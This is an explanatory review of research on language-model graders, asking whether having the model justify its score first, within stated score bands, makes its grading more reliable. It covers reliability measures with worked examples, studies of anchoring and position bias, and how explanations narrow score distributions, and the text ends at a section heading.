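# Does asking a language model to justify its score first, within stated score ranges, make its grading more reliable?

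## The grading prompt and what "reliable" means

A large language model can score a piece of work when given the work and a set of instructions in a prompt. Researchers call a model in this role a judge, an evaluator or an autograder, and "grader" here covers all three. Education researchers have tried graders on essays and exam scripts, and AI developers use them to score other models' answers, because human marking is slow and expensive. Advice on wording the prompt very often recommends making the grader justify its score before giving it, and describing what work in each score range looks like.

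The following prompt, invented for a first-year history essay, takes both pieces of advice.

> Mark the essay below, which answers the question "Did railways cause Britain's industrial growth?" Judge it on these criteria:
>
> - Argument: the essay takes a position and defends it against at least one objection.
> - Evidence: accurate facts, dates or figures support each main claim.
> - Structure: the paragraphs follow a logical order and the sentences are clear.
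>
> Give a score from 0 to 100, using these bands:
>
> 70–100, excellent: an independent argument, a serious answer to objections, precise evidence throughout.
>
> 60–69, good: a clear argument with relevant evidence, but little attention to objections.
>
> 50–59, fair: mostly description, with a thin argument and some unsupported claims.
>
> 40–49, weak: some relevant facts, but no sustained argument.
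>
> 0–39, fail: little relevant material, or serious errors throughout.
>
> First write a justification of about 100 words that covers each criterion and points to passages in the essay. Then, on the last line, write "Score:" followed by a whole number.
>
> Essay: (the student's text goes here)

This prompt has three parts, and a designer could remove any one of them and keep the others. The first is the justification. The prompt is justification-first because it asks for the justification before the score. A score-first prompt reverses that order, and in direct scoring the grader writes only a number. The second part is the bands, which are numeric ranges that each have a level description. A designer could keep the descriptions and drop the numbers, or leave only a scale of 0 to 100. The third is the bullet points, which list the criteria separately instead of in one paragraph. The criteria,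 level descriptions and bands together make up the rubric. Some prompts also include a reference answer, which is an official or model answer for comparison. An experiment that adds several of these at once cannot show which of them changed the scores.

### Why the order could matter

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, including both the prompt and its own output. It then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats.

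Let $x$ stand for the prompt with the essay in it, $r$ for the reasons and $s$ for the score. A direct-scoring grader draws its score from $P(s \mid x)$. A justification-first grader writes $r$ first and then draws the score from $P(s \mid x, r)$, so its overall chance of giving a particular score is an average over all the justifications it might have written:

$$P(s \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(s \mid x, r)$$

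If the model writes its justification first and happens to remark that the evidence is thin, it becomes more likely to give a score in the fifties. When the prompt asks for the score first, the model has already written the number before it starts explaining, so the explanation can't change it.

The argument shows that early reasons can affect the score, but not that they improve it, since a mistaken remark in the first sentence affects the score just as a sound one does. Experiments find that the order of reasons shifts scores and that a written explanation can narrow the spread of scores a grader might give, but either change could make the grading better or worse.

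Prompt designers can easily put the score before the justification by accident. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) required a structured record with a field for the score followed by a field for the justification, which makes the prompt score-first, whatever they intended. Reasoning models, by contrast, work through a problem in text before they answer, regardless of the prompt, so even a bare number may come after a page of reasoning.

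### Where the practice came from: the 2023 papers

The practice took shape in 2023. That year's results are now of historical interest, because they come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced.

An early template for comparing two chatbots, from the team behind the open chatbot Vicuna, put two scores on the first line and an explanation below. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) objected in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that an explanation the model writes afterwards cannot support the scores. They tested both orders on 80 questions for which three people had voted on the better answer. GPT-4 matched the majority vote 52.7% of the time with scores first and 56.5% with the explanation first. ChatGPT's agreement rose from 44.4% to 52.6%. GPT-4's gain is about three questions out of 80, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

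Justification-first grading then became standard through MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for testing chatbots. The single-answer prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) lists factors such as accuracy and depth, then requires a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10. It does not define score bands. In the paper's best-known result, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on which of two answers was better more than 80% of the time, excluding ties, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. With ties included, GPT-4's single-answer ratings agreed with people on 60% of first-turn comparisons, while people agreed with each other on 63%. Neither result isolates the effect of the explanation, because both were measured using the whole prompt.

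*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), another paper from that spring, had the model write a list of general evaluation steps, such as reading the article and comparing the summary with it. Liu, Iter and colleagues pasted the list into the prompt and called it a chain of thought. The output form specified "scores ONLY", so the grader wrote nothing about the particular summary it was scoring, although people often cite the paper as a source for reasoning before scoring. With GPT-4, the average rank correlation with human ratings of news summaries was 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without them. The paper also reported that one digit often dominated the scores, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. This crowding of scores in the middle of the scale is called central tendency. To correct it, G-EVAL weighted each possible score by the probability the model gave it and added up the results.

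*A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) tested those general steps on GPT-3.5 and found no consistent gain. For news summaries, the steps raised the correlation with human ratings on coherence, consistency and relevance, but lowered it on fluency. For dialogue, they made no significant difference to the correlation on three of the four qualities and lowered it on the fourth.

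Chiang and Lee also compared asking for a score alone with asking for a score and an explanation of the particular text. For the coherence of summaries, the correlation was 0.344 with a score alone, 0.557 with the score first and an explanation after it, and 0.635 with the analysis first. For relevance, the correlation was higher with the score first (0.509) than with the analysis first (0.444). Overall, they found no significant difference between the two orders, and they advised always asking for an explanation.

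Asking for an explanation can improve grading even when the score comes first, because the instruction to explain is in the prompt and so is part of $x$. The explanation itself comes too late to affect the score. Chiang and Lee suggest that the instruction pushes the model towards ratings that are easier to explain, and that such ratings tend to be closer to human ones. This is a guess that their experiment does not test.

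### Four meanings of "reliable"

The 2023 papers mostly judged a prompt by how well its scores matched human judgments, which is only one meaning of "reliable". Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, found that some studies use the word for agreement with people, others for accuracy, and many without defining it. They define it as consistency over repeated judgments, so a grader can be reliable in their sense and always wrong. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine consistency, robustness and alignment with human judgment in one definition. A prompt can improve one of these properties and damage another, so it is better to treat four of them separately.

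Repeatability is how close a grader's scores are when it grades the same work again under the same prompt. Scores vary between runs because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the output nearly constant. But Schroeder and Wood-Doughty point out that the resulting score is still a single sample from the model and can be misleading.

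Human agreement is how closely the scores match those of human markers. Score inflation means the scores are higher on average than the chosen standard, usually the human marks. Discrimination is how far apart the grader places work of different quality, and central tendency reduces it.

### The measures

Suppose there are $n$ pieces of work, and that piece $i$ has a human mark $h_i$ and a grader's score $g_i$. Three measures use the differences between them:

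$$\text{mean bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i - h_i)$$

$$\text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |g_i - h_i|$$

$$\text{root mean squared error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i - h_i)^2}$$

Mean bias measures inflation, but errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a grader can have no mean bias and still be wrong about every essay. Mean absolute error is the average size of an error in marks. Root mean squared error gives large errors extra weight because it squares each error before averaging, so one error of 20 marks counts as much in the sum as four errors of 10.

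Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. With $\bar g$ and $\bar h$ for the two averages, Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)(h_i - \bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2 \, \sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}}$$

and runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's version applies the same formula to ranks. Adding ten marks to every score leaves $r$ exactly as it was, which is why Tonmoy and colleagues warn that correlation measures association and not agreement.

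Quadratic weighted kappa does penalise such a shift. It is the most common measure in studies of essay grading, according to the research synthesis *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), with Pearson's $r$ next. Let $O_{ij}$ be the share of works that received mark $i$ from the human and $j$ from the grader, and $E_{ij}$ the share one would expect if someone shuffled the grader's scores at random among the works. Kappa compares the average squared gap between the two marks with the average that shuffling would give:

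$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) follows a convention that calls values from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial" agreement and higher values "almost perfect". It also notes that kappa depends on the scale and on how the scores are spread out. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), both human and model scores clustered around their averages, which can make kappa misleadingly high or low. The paper therefore also reports how often two scores fell within one point of each other.

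The last two measures work for any number of markers, or for repeated runs of one grader, so researchers use them for repeatability as well as for human agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between scores of the same work, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the pool. *Rating Roulette* (2025) applied alpha to three runs of each grader on MT-Bench and found 0.265 for Llama 3.1 and 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1, both below the usual threshold of 0.8 for good agreement.

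The intraclass correlation asks how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the works. The common form for single scores divides the variance between works by the total variance:

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{V_I}{V_I + V_R + V_E}$$

Here $V_I$ is the variance between works, $V_R$ is the variance between markers or runs, and $V_E$ is the variance that remains. With $k$ markers or runs, researchers estimate all three from the mean squares $M_I$, $M_R$ and $M_E$ of an analysis of variance: $V_E = M_E$, $V_I = (M_I - M_E)/k$ and $V_R = (M_R - M_E)/n$.

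### Two graders, five essays

Suppose five essays have human marks of 45, 55, 62, 68 and 75. Grader A scores every essay 8 points above its human mark, returning 53, 63, 70, 76 and 83. Grader B returns 62 for every essay. Each grader gives the same scores every time it runs.

| Measure, against the human marks | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean bias | +8 | +1 |
| Mean absolute error | 8 | 8.6 |
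| Root mean squared error | 8 | 10.4 |
| Pearson's correlation | 1 | undefined |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.77 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.81 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of scores (human: 10.4) | 10.4 | 0 |

On mean bias alone, B looks far better. On mean absolute error there is little between them. Yet A ranks the essays perfectly, and subtracting 8 would make every score right, while no adjustment can recover from B's scores which essay was best. B's correlation is undefined because the formula divides by the spread of its scores, which is zero. (Its alpha sits a little above zero only because there are so few essays.)

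A's scores would still do damage if nobody corrected them. Under the bands in the sample prompt, A puts four of the five essays in too high a band, yet its kappa of 0.77 counts as "substantial". B puts two essays in the right band, while A puts only one there. For reasons like these, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) counts a grader as well aligned only if its kappa is near 1 and its mean bias is close to 0.

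In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers three times each on a scale of 0 to 100, using a prompt that described five score bands. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, gave 97.3% of the answers the same score all three times. However, its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters and were 23 points higher on average, with a mean absolute error of 27.7. The human raters agreed closely with each other, so they are unlikely to be the source of the gap. Both models were weak by current standards, and Tiwari did not test a prompt without bands, so the result does not show whether the bands helped. It does show that a model given score bands can repeat its scores almost perfectly and still grade far too generously.

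A grader that compares two answers can also behave like Grader B, because if it always prefers whichever answer comes first, it repeats itself perfectly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 models and 541,000 judgments, found that high repeatability often hides a strong bias of this kind.

Different measures of repeatability can also lead to different conclusions. In Tonmoy and colleagues' exam study, intraclass correlations over five runs were fairly high, ranging from 0.79 to 0.87, but between 50% and 64% of the individual marks changed at least once. This is probably because the criteria were worth anywhere from half a mark to four marks, and with so much variation between items, small changes from run to run barely affect the coefficient. Those changes would matter more than the coefficient to a student on a grade boundary.

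Agreement with people is only as good a test of a grader as the human marks are. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model graders and three people scored legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. The models agreed with each other far more than the people did, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09 on comprehensiveness. Each model correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the models share a pattern of their own and do not reproduce human judgment. That may well be right, but the human markers disagreed so much that even a very good grader would have struggled to match their average.

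## Reasons before the score, after it, or not at all

In 2024, two research teams tested how the order of score and reasons affects the grading of dialogue. Like the 2023 papers, these experiments are now mostly of historical interest, but both have weaknesses that later work repeats.

In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) grouped dialogues written by a language model into 25 sets of four to six. Each set contained at least one fault, such as repetition or a contradiction between two dialogues. Two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4 scored every set ten times under each of six output instructions, on a scale from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems).

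One of the instructions asked for JSON, a text format made of named fields. GPT-4-0613 gave an average score of 5.34 when the field for reasons came first, 3.26 when the score came first, and 3.13 when it gave no reasons. Asking for reasons after the score therefore made almost no difference to this model's average. Chen and colleagues found the reasons similar in both orders, so much the same complaints went with a score of about 3 when the score came first and about 5 when the reasons did.

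The experiment did not compare the scores with human marks, so the shift can't show which order was more accurate. If people had given these dialogues an average of 6, the reasons-first scores would be closer, but if the average had been 3, the score-first scores would be. The harsher scores aren't necessarily better just because every set contained a fault, since a little repetition might deserve only a 3. The experiment also had no faultless dialogues, so it can't show whether the model became better at noticing faults or just harsher on everything. The reasons field carried the instruction to "point out the issues", and after listing several faults, a model may well score harshly whatever it has read.

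The effect also depended on the model and the rest of the prompt. GPT-4-1106, a later version, averaged 7.54 with reasons first and 7.69 with the score first. The prompt included five special rules, including one to give the number of issues more weight than their impact. When the team removed these rules and tested one set again, most scores fell and the differences between the output instructions shrank.

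Jia, Komma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement*, did have human ratings, from an internal Amazon dataset in which people had rated dialogues from 1 to 5. They counted any dialogue rated 3 or below as a defect. Falcon-7b-instruct, a small open model, graded the dialogues with a rating-first prompt and an analysis-first prompt. The analysis-first prompt did better on 12 of 14 metrics.

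That percentage overstates the evidence, because 12 of the 14 metrics are computed from the same defect-or-not decisions. With the rating first, the model labelled nearly every dialogue a defect and recognised only 1% of the satisfactory ones. It was right 59% of the time, the same as if it had answered "defect" every time, because 59% of the dialogues were defects. With the analysis first, it recognised 39% of the satisfactory dialogues and was right 67% of the time. Its rank correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.10 to 0.23, which is still weak.

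The analysis-first prompt also listed four things to analyse, including the user's goal and feedback, so some of the gain may come from that list rather than from the order. When Jia and colleagues looked at the failures, they found that rating-first scores did not always match the reasons that followed, while analysis-first scores did. They think this match explains the improvement, and they may be right, but a score can match its reasons even when both are wrong.

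Putting the reasons first made GPT-4-0613 harsher and Falcon more lenient, so a designer can't assume that the change shifts every model's scores in the same direction and correct for it.

### Removing the explanation

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested what happens when the grader gives no explanation. Their test suite, SAGE, needs no human marks because it only checks whether a grader's judgments are consistent with each other. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The grader compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, for a total of 19,500 judgments.

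Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the grader prefers answer $i$ when it sees $i$ first and $j$ second, −1 if it prefers $j$, and 0 for a tie. A consistent grader always has $y_{ij} = -y_{ji}$. The instability on a question is the share of pairs for which this fails:

$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}[y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}]$$

SAGE has an easy set and a hard set. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, and they are close in quality. The main prompt required an explanation followed by a verdict, while a second version allowed only the verdict.

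On the easy set, removing the explanation made 10 of the 13 models less stable. On the hard set, it made 7 less stable and 6 more stable. The table shows the instability of seven of the models (lower is better).

| Model | Easy, with explanation | Easy, without | Hard, with explanation | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.082 | 0.250 | 0.244 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.115 | 0.142 | 0.396 | 0.413 |
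| GPT-5 Chat | 0.143 | 0.152 | 0.436 | 0.447 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.157 | 0.129 | 0.467 | 0.349 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.164 | 0.152 | 0.502 | 0.417 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.413 | 0.649 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.364 | 0.573 | 0.625 |

The larger changes are unlikely to be due to chance, because instability had a standard deviation below 0.003 when the team ran two of the models ten times each.

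Feng and colleagues suggest that weaker models need the explanation on hard comparisons and the strongest ones don't, but the results fit this only loosely. GPT-4o mini, the second least stable model on the hard set with an explanation, improved without one. Qwen3-4B, which is much smaller than Qwen3-30B, barely changed (0.388 with an explanation, 0.386 without).

A better clue may be situational preference, the team's term for a grader applying different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. When two answers are nearly equal, a grader that has to explain its choice must find some difference between them, and the difference it picks could easily depend on which answer came first. In a separate test, the team had the model write one rubric per question and reuse it for every pair, which reduced instability by 16.1%.

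Across the 13 models, instability correlated at 0.89 with the error rate on RewardBench2, a benchmark that labels the better answers. But that correlation compares different models using the same prompt, so it doesn't show that a prompt that makes one model more stable also makes it more accurate.

SAGE mostly compares answers in pairs, whereas someone marking essays usually scores one at a time. In one part of the study, the models scored each answer separately, and the team checked whether the higher-scoring answer also won the direct comparison. Without explanations, the scores and comparisons agreed less often for nine of the 13 models on the easy set and more often for nine of the 13 on the hard set. So for single scores too, the explanation seems to help when the differences in quality are obvious, and may hurt when they are small.

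### Models that reason before they answer

The Qwen3 models let researchers switch built-in reasoning on and off, so they can compare the two modes within one model. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) does this for three small versions with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

Their test was RewardBench, a collection of paired answers in which one answer is known to be better. The prompt was the same in both modes, and each model judged every pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, first with reasoning off and then with it on. Guessing would score about 50%.

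| Category | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 44.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 → 48.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 84.2 → 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 51.5 → 70.3 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

These gains in accuracy, measured against known answers, are much larger than any in the 2024 experiments, but they vary by model and task. The 4-billion-parameter model was already right on about 95% of ordinary chat pairs, so reasoning had few errors to correct. In Chat Hard, which contains subtler comparisons, reasoning corrected 22.5% of its choices and made 4.0% wrong. The smallest model stayed below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety with and without reasoning, which suggests that reasoning can't help much if the model isn't capable enough to judge the answers.

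Reasoning also raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average consistency when the two answers swapped places, from 83.4% to 91.3%. In SAGE, adding a written explanation did not reliably improve consistency on difficult pairs.

Even with reasoning off, though, the models were probably writing a short explanation, because the computation Jayarao and colleagues estimated for that output is too high for a bare verdict. If so, the table shows the advantage of trained reasoning over a brief explanation, which would make it a poor guide to what an instruction to explain can achieve.

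Safety was the exception. With reasoning off, a rubric for each type of safety question raised the 4-billion-parameter model from 84.2% to 95.3%, above the 87.7% it reached with reasoning and no rubric. The rubrics gave the model the marking policy, such as when a refusal was the correct answer, which it couldn't have worked out by reasoning longer.

### Do the written reasons produce the score?

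It is natural to read a justification-first answer as an account of how the grader reached its score. One way to test this is to add something irrelevant to the prompt, such as a label or an old score, and see whether it affects the result. If $c$ is the irrelevant cue and $x$ is the rest of the prompt, the chance of a particular score is

$$P(s \mid x, c) = \sum_r P(r \mid x, c)\, P(s \mid x, c, r)$$

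The cue appears twice on the right. Even when the reasons come first, the cue can change which reasons the model writes, and it can also change the score directly, because the whole prompt is still part of the model's input when it writes the number.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier score as the cue. This happens in practice when a system sends work back for revision and leaves the earlier score in the prompt. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts on a six-band scale from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt labelled the text a revision and included an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was a random number below the pass mark of 4, unrelated to the text's quality.

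Average scores fell for all eight models, and for seven of them the 95% interval excluded zero. The drop ranged from 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the drop may come from the word "revision" or the attempt number, because the prompt introduced both along with the score.

The team then tried to reduce the bias in GPT-4.1 with chain-of-thought prompting, asking it to analyse the answer before scoring, take each criterion separately with evidence, and base the score only on that analysis. Without a prior score in the prompt, this raised the average from 4.25 to 4.46. With a prior score, the average barely changed, from 3.82 to 3.83, so the drop caused by the prior score grew from 0.43 to 0.63. Each extra point in the irrelevant prior score also added 0.51 to GPT-4.1's own score, compared with 0.27 under the original prompt.

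This test used one model and one summary, so the exact figures mean little for other work. The study also lists the score before the rationale in its output fields. If GPT-4.1 filled them in that order, its analysis came too late to affect the score. Tonmoy and colleagues' exam prompt had the same flaw. The result is good evidence that telling a model to analyse first may not protect it from a misleading cue, but weaker evidence about what happens when the model actually does so.

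Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 campaign messages that people had sorted into three compliance classes. On the 219 messages that an older classifier had labelled correctly, adding a wrong prior label cut GPT-4.1's accuracy by 7.8 percentage points with the original prompt and by 5.5 points with step-by-step analysis. The difference between the two drops is too uncertain to show that analysis helped.

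The analysis instruction changed many of the labels even when there was no misleading cue. On the 219 messages, GPT-4.1 got 167 right with the original prompt and 149 with analysis. On the other 222, which the older classifier had got wrong, it went from 48 right to 82. Overall accuracy rose from 49% to 52%, because the gain on the second group outweighed the loss on the first.

Built-in reasoning may offer more protection. Jayarao and colleagues added a sentence to some prompts saying that 90% of people preferred one of the answers. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was consistent 86.6% of the time with reasoning off and 91.8% with it on. The improvement is modest, and the test used a different model and a different kind of cue.

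In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare pairs of summaries, and examined both their verdicts and their explanations. In most of the tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same meaning. The prompt labelled one as written by a language model and the other as produced by an older summarising method. Since the labels contained no information about the texts, changing them should not have affected the verdict or the explanation.

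Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations differed by an average of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). These figures are only a rough guide because they depend on the software that compares the texts. But if the same verdict on the same summaries can come with such different explanations, a reader can't safely treat any of them as the cause of the verdict.

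In another test, the graders first saw false labels and then learned the true ones. With a plain prompt, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. A prompt that named four criteria, which the paper calls structured chain-of-thought, did no better, at 76% to 82%. But the printed version of this prompt puts the verdict before the explanation, so the graders may not have reasoned before giving their verdicts.

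Tapwal and colleagues then enforced the order with a method called Proof-Before-Preference. The grader writes notes on each criterion, with quotations but no verdict, and cannot revise them afterward. It then scores each criterion using only the notes, and the scores decide the ranking. With this method, only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed after the true labels appeared.

This shows that written reasons can largely determine a verdict if the grader may use nothing else, but not that the reasons are any good. The grader wrote its notes while it could see the false labels, so if a label influenced the notes, keeping them unchanged preserves that mistake. Most of the stability comes from the rule that the notes can't change.

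A test with padded summaries is more informative because the padding was there when the grader wrote its notes. The team added redundant text to one summary and measured how many verdicts moved towards it. The shift was 4 to 11 percentage points with the plain prompt, 9 to 14 with the four criteria, and at most 2 with Proof-Before-Preference. Part of that advantage may arise because Proof-Before-Preference produces more ties. The study covers only summaries and small models and gives no confidence intervals, but it makes a reasonable case for collecting evidence in a separate step when irrelevant cues are a serious concern.

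### What a justification adds to a reasoning model

A reasoning model reasons before it starts its answer, so the order of the score and the justification should matter less than it did for GPT-4-0613. But neither Feng and colleagues nor Jayarao and colleagues tested the order on a reasoning model.

SAGE gives some idea of how much an explanation adds to a model's own reasoning, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are both reasoning models. On easy pairs, removing the explanation made Gemini inconsistent on one more pair in every hundred and DeepSeek-R1 on almost three more. On hard pairs, Gemini became very slightly more consistent and DeepSeek-R1 slightly less. The benefit of an explanation was therefore small, and on hard pairs it did not appear for both models. Feng and colleagues also saw only a minor improvement when they raised the reasoning setting of gpt-oss-120b from low to high.

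The instruction can still help if it adds information the model doesn't already have. "Check whether the essay answers at least one objection, and quote the passage" gives the model a standard to apply, while "Justify your score" adds very little. The results with the safety rubrics suggest that a standard can help more than extra reasoning. But the instruction to check for an answered objection could also go in the rubric, and none of these experiments shows that it works better in a request for a justification.

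A justification also gives a human marker claims to check. If one claim is that an essay never mentions wages, the marker can search the essay for wages. This makes factual mistakes easier to catch, even if the justification is a poor explanation of why the model gave a score of 64 instead of 58.

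## How a written explanation narrows the spread of possible scores

When a language model gives an answer 7 out of 9, 7 is one of several tokens it could have written, and 8 may have been almost as likely. The probabilities of all the possible scores make up the score distribution. Most grading software keeps only the score the model wrote. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how much is lost by discarding the rest of the distribution, and how a written explanation changes the distribution.

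Let $p_k$ be the probability the grader gives to score $k$, on a scale from 1 to $K$. There are two common ways to turn the distribution into a single score:

$$\text{most likely score} = \arg\max_k \, p_k \qquad\qquad \text{mean score} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} k \, p_k$$

In 2023, G-EVAL weighted each possible score by its probability and summed the results to get a mean score. In the invented example below, the two answers have the same most likely score but different means.

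| | Chance of 6 | Chance of 7 | Chance of 8 | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7 | 7.2 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 7 | 6.8 |

The two answers tie on their most likely score, but A has a slightly higher mean because the grader was leaning towards 8 for A and towards 6 for B. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows formally that many different distributions share the same most likely score, so the grader's leaning can't be recovered from that score alone. The mean also hides how spread out the distribution is, since a 7 given with certainty and an even split between 5 and 9 both average 7.

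### The same prompt with and without an explanation

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which was trained specifically for grading. They used 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human voters were unanimous. In the simplest setting, the grader scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, and the answer with the higher score won. The grader earned one point for picking the right winner and half a point for a tie.

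One prompt told the model to write a short explanation and then give a score, and the other told it to give a score with no explanation. Both listed the same qualities, such as accuracy and depth, and neither described what any score meant. This comparison therefore isolates the effect of explaining first better than most of the earlier experiments, in which the prompts also differed in other ways.

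The explanation made the distribution much narrower. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's average standard deviation on RewardBench fell from 0.103 without an explanation to 0.039 with one, and Llama's fell from 0.101 to 0.060. On the original scale, GPT-4o's fell from about 0.8 of a point to 0.3.

The next table gives the accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent, when the models scored each answer separately.

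| Model | Most likely score, with explanation | Most likely score, without | Mean score, with explanation | Mean score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

The mean score was more accurate than the most likely score for every model, with or without an explanation, and its advantage was larger without one. Removing the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points with the mean, but only 1.4 with the most likely score. GPT-4o's most likely score was slightly more accurate with the explanation.

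Wang and colleagues also had the models score both answers in a single prompt. Across the two scoring settings, when using the mean, the models graded better without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. The small models did so in 24 of 30. GPT-4o did better without an explanation in six of its ten comparisons, worse in three and equally well in one. So for the strongest model in the study, using the mean mattered more than dropping the explanation.

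GPT-4o's small advantage without an explanation also disappeared on a scale from 1 to 99, which is closer to percentage marking. On that scale, its accuracy using the mean was 87.4% with an explanation and 86.7% without one on RewardBench, and 84.8% with and 82.9% without on MT-Bench. Llama still did better without the explanation on both benchmarks. The narrowing clearly harmed the small models' scoring, but there is little evidence that it harmed GPT-4o's.

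Most of the mean's advantage over the most likely score comes from breaking ties. Without an explanation, GPT-4o gave both answers the same most likely score on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean was higher for the right answer on 72% of those pairs. Since a tie already counts as half correct, breaking these ties adds nearly 4 percentage points to overall accuracy, almost the whole gap between 84.0% for the most likely score and 88.0% for the mean. With an explanation, only 13% of pairs were tied, but the mean was higher for the right answer on just 64% of them.

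A marker who has to report whole numbers can still get part of this benefit by rounding the mean. Without an explanation, the rounded mean was right 85.2% of the time for GPT-4o and 75.0% for Llama, which is 1.2 and 2.8 percentage points better than using the most likely score.

### Why steadier scores can carry less information

Wang and colleagues think the explanation narrows the distribution because writing it commits the model to one line of reasoning and removes its initial uncertainty. Suppose a direct-scoring grader gives an essay a 55% chance of a 6 and a 45% chance of a 7. If it first writes that the essay's evidence is weak, the chance of a 6 might rise to 95%. Repeated draws of the score would then almost always give 6, making the score more repeatable. But the essay's scores would also look just like those of an essay that was never close to a 7, so the grader would be worse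 at telling the two apart.

Even the improvement in repeatability depends on the explanation staying the same. With $x$ for the prompt, $r$ for the explanation and $s$ for the score, the total variance of the score splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_r\big[\operatorname{Var}(s \mid x, r)\big]}_{\text{spread after a given explanation}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_r\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid x, r]\big)}_{\text{spread between explanations}}$$

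Wang and colleagues had the model write one explanation per answer, always choosing the most likely next token, and measured the spread of score probabilities only after that explanation. A grader might write a harsh explanation half the time and then give a 5, and otherwise write a kind one and give a 7. Its distribution would be very narrow on every run, but its scores would often differ by two points. The drop from 0.103 to 0.039 therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o would repeat its scores if it wrote a new explanation each time.

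Some of the spread in a model's possible scores reflects real disagreement about the work. On 961 MT-Bench comparisons with more than one human vote, GPT-4o's score distributions tended to be wider where people disagreed more. The rank correlation was weak, 0.24 without an explanation and 0.21 with one. For Llama, it was 0.14 without an explanation and 0.21 with one. So although the explanation narrowed the distributions, it did not consistently weaken this correlation.

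### Choosing between two answers

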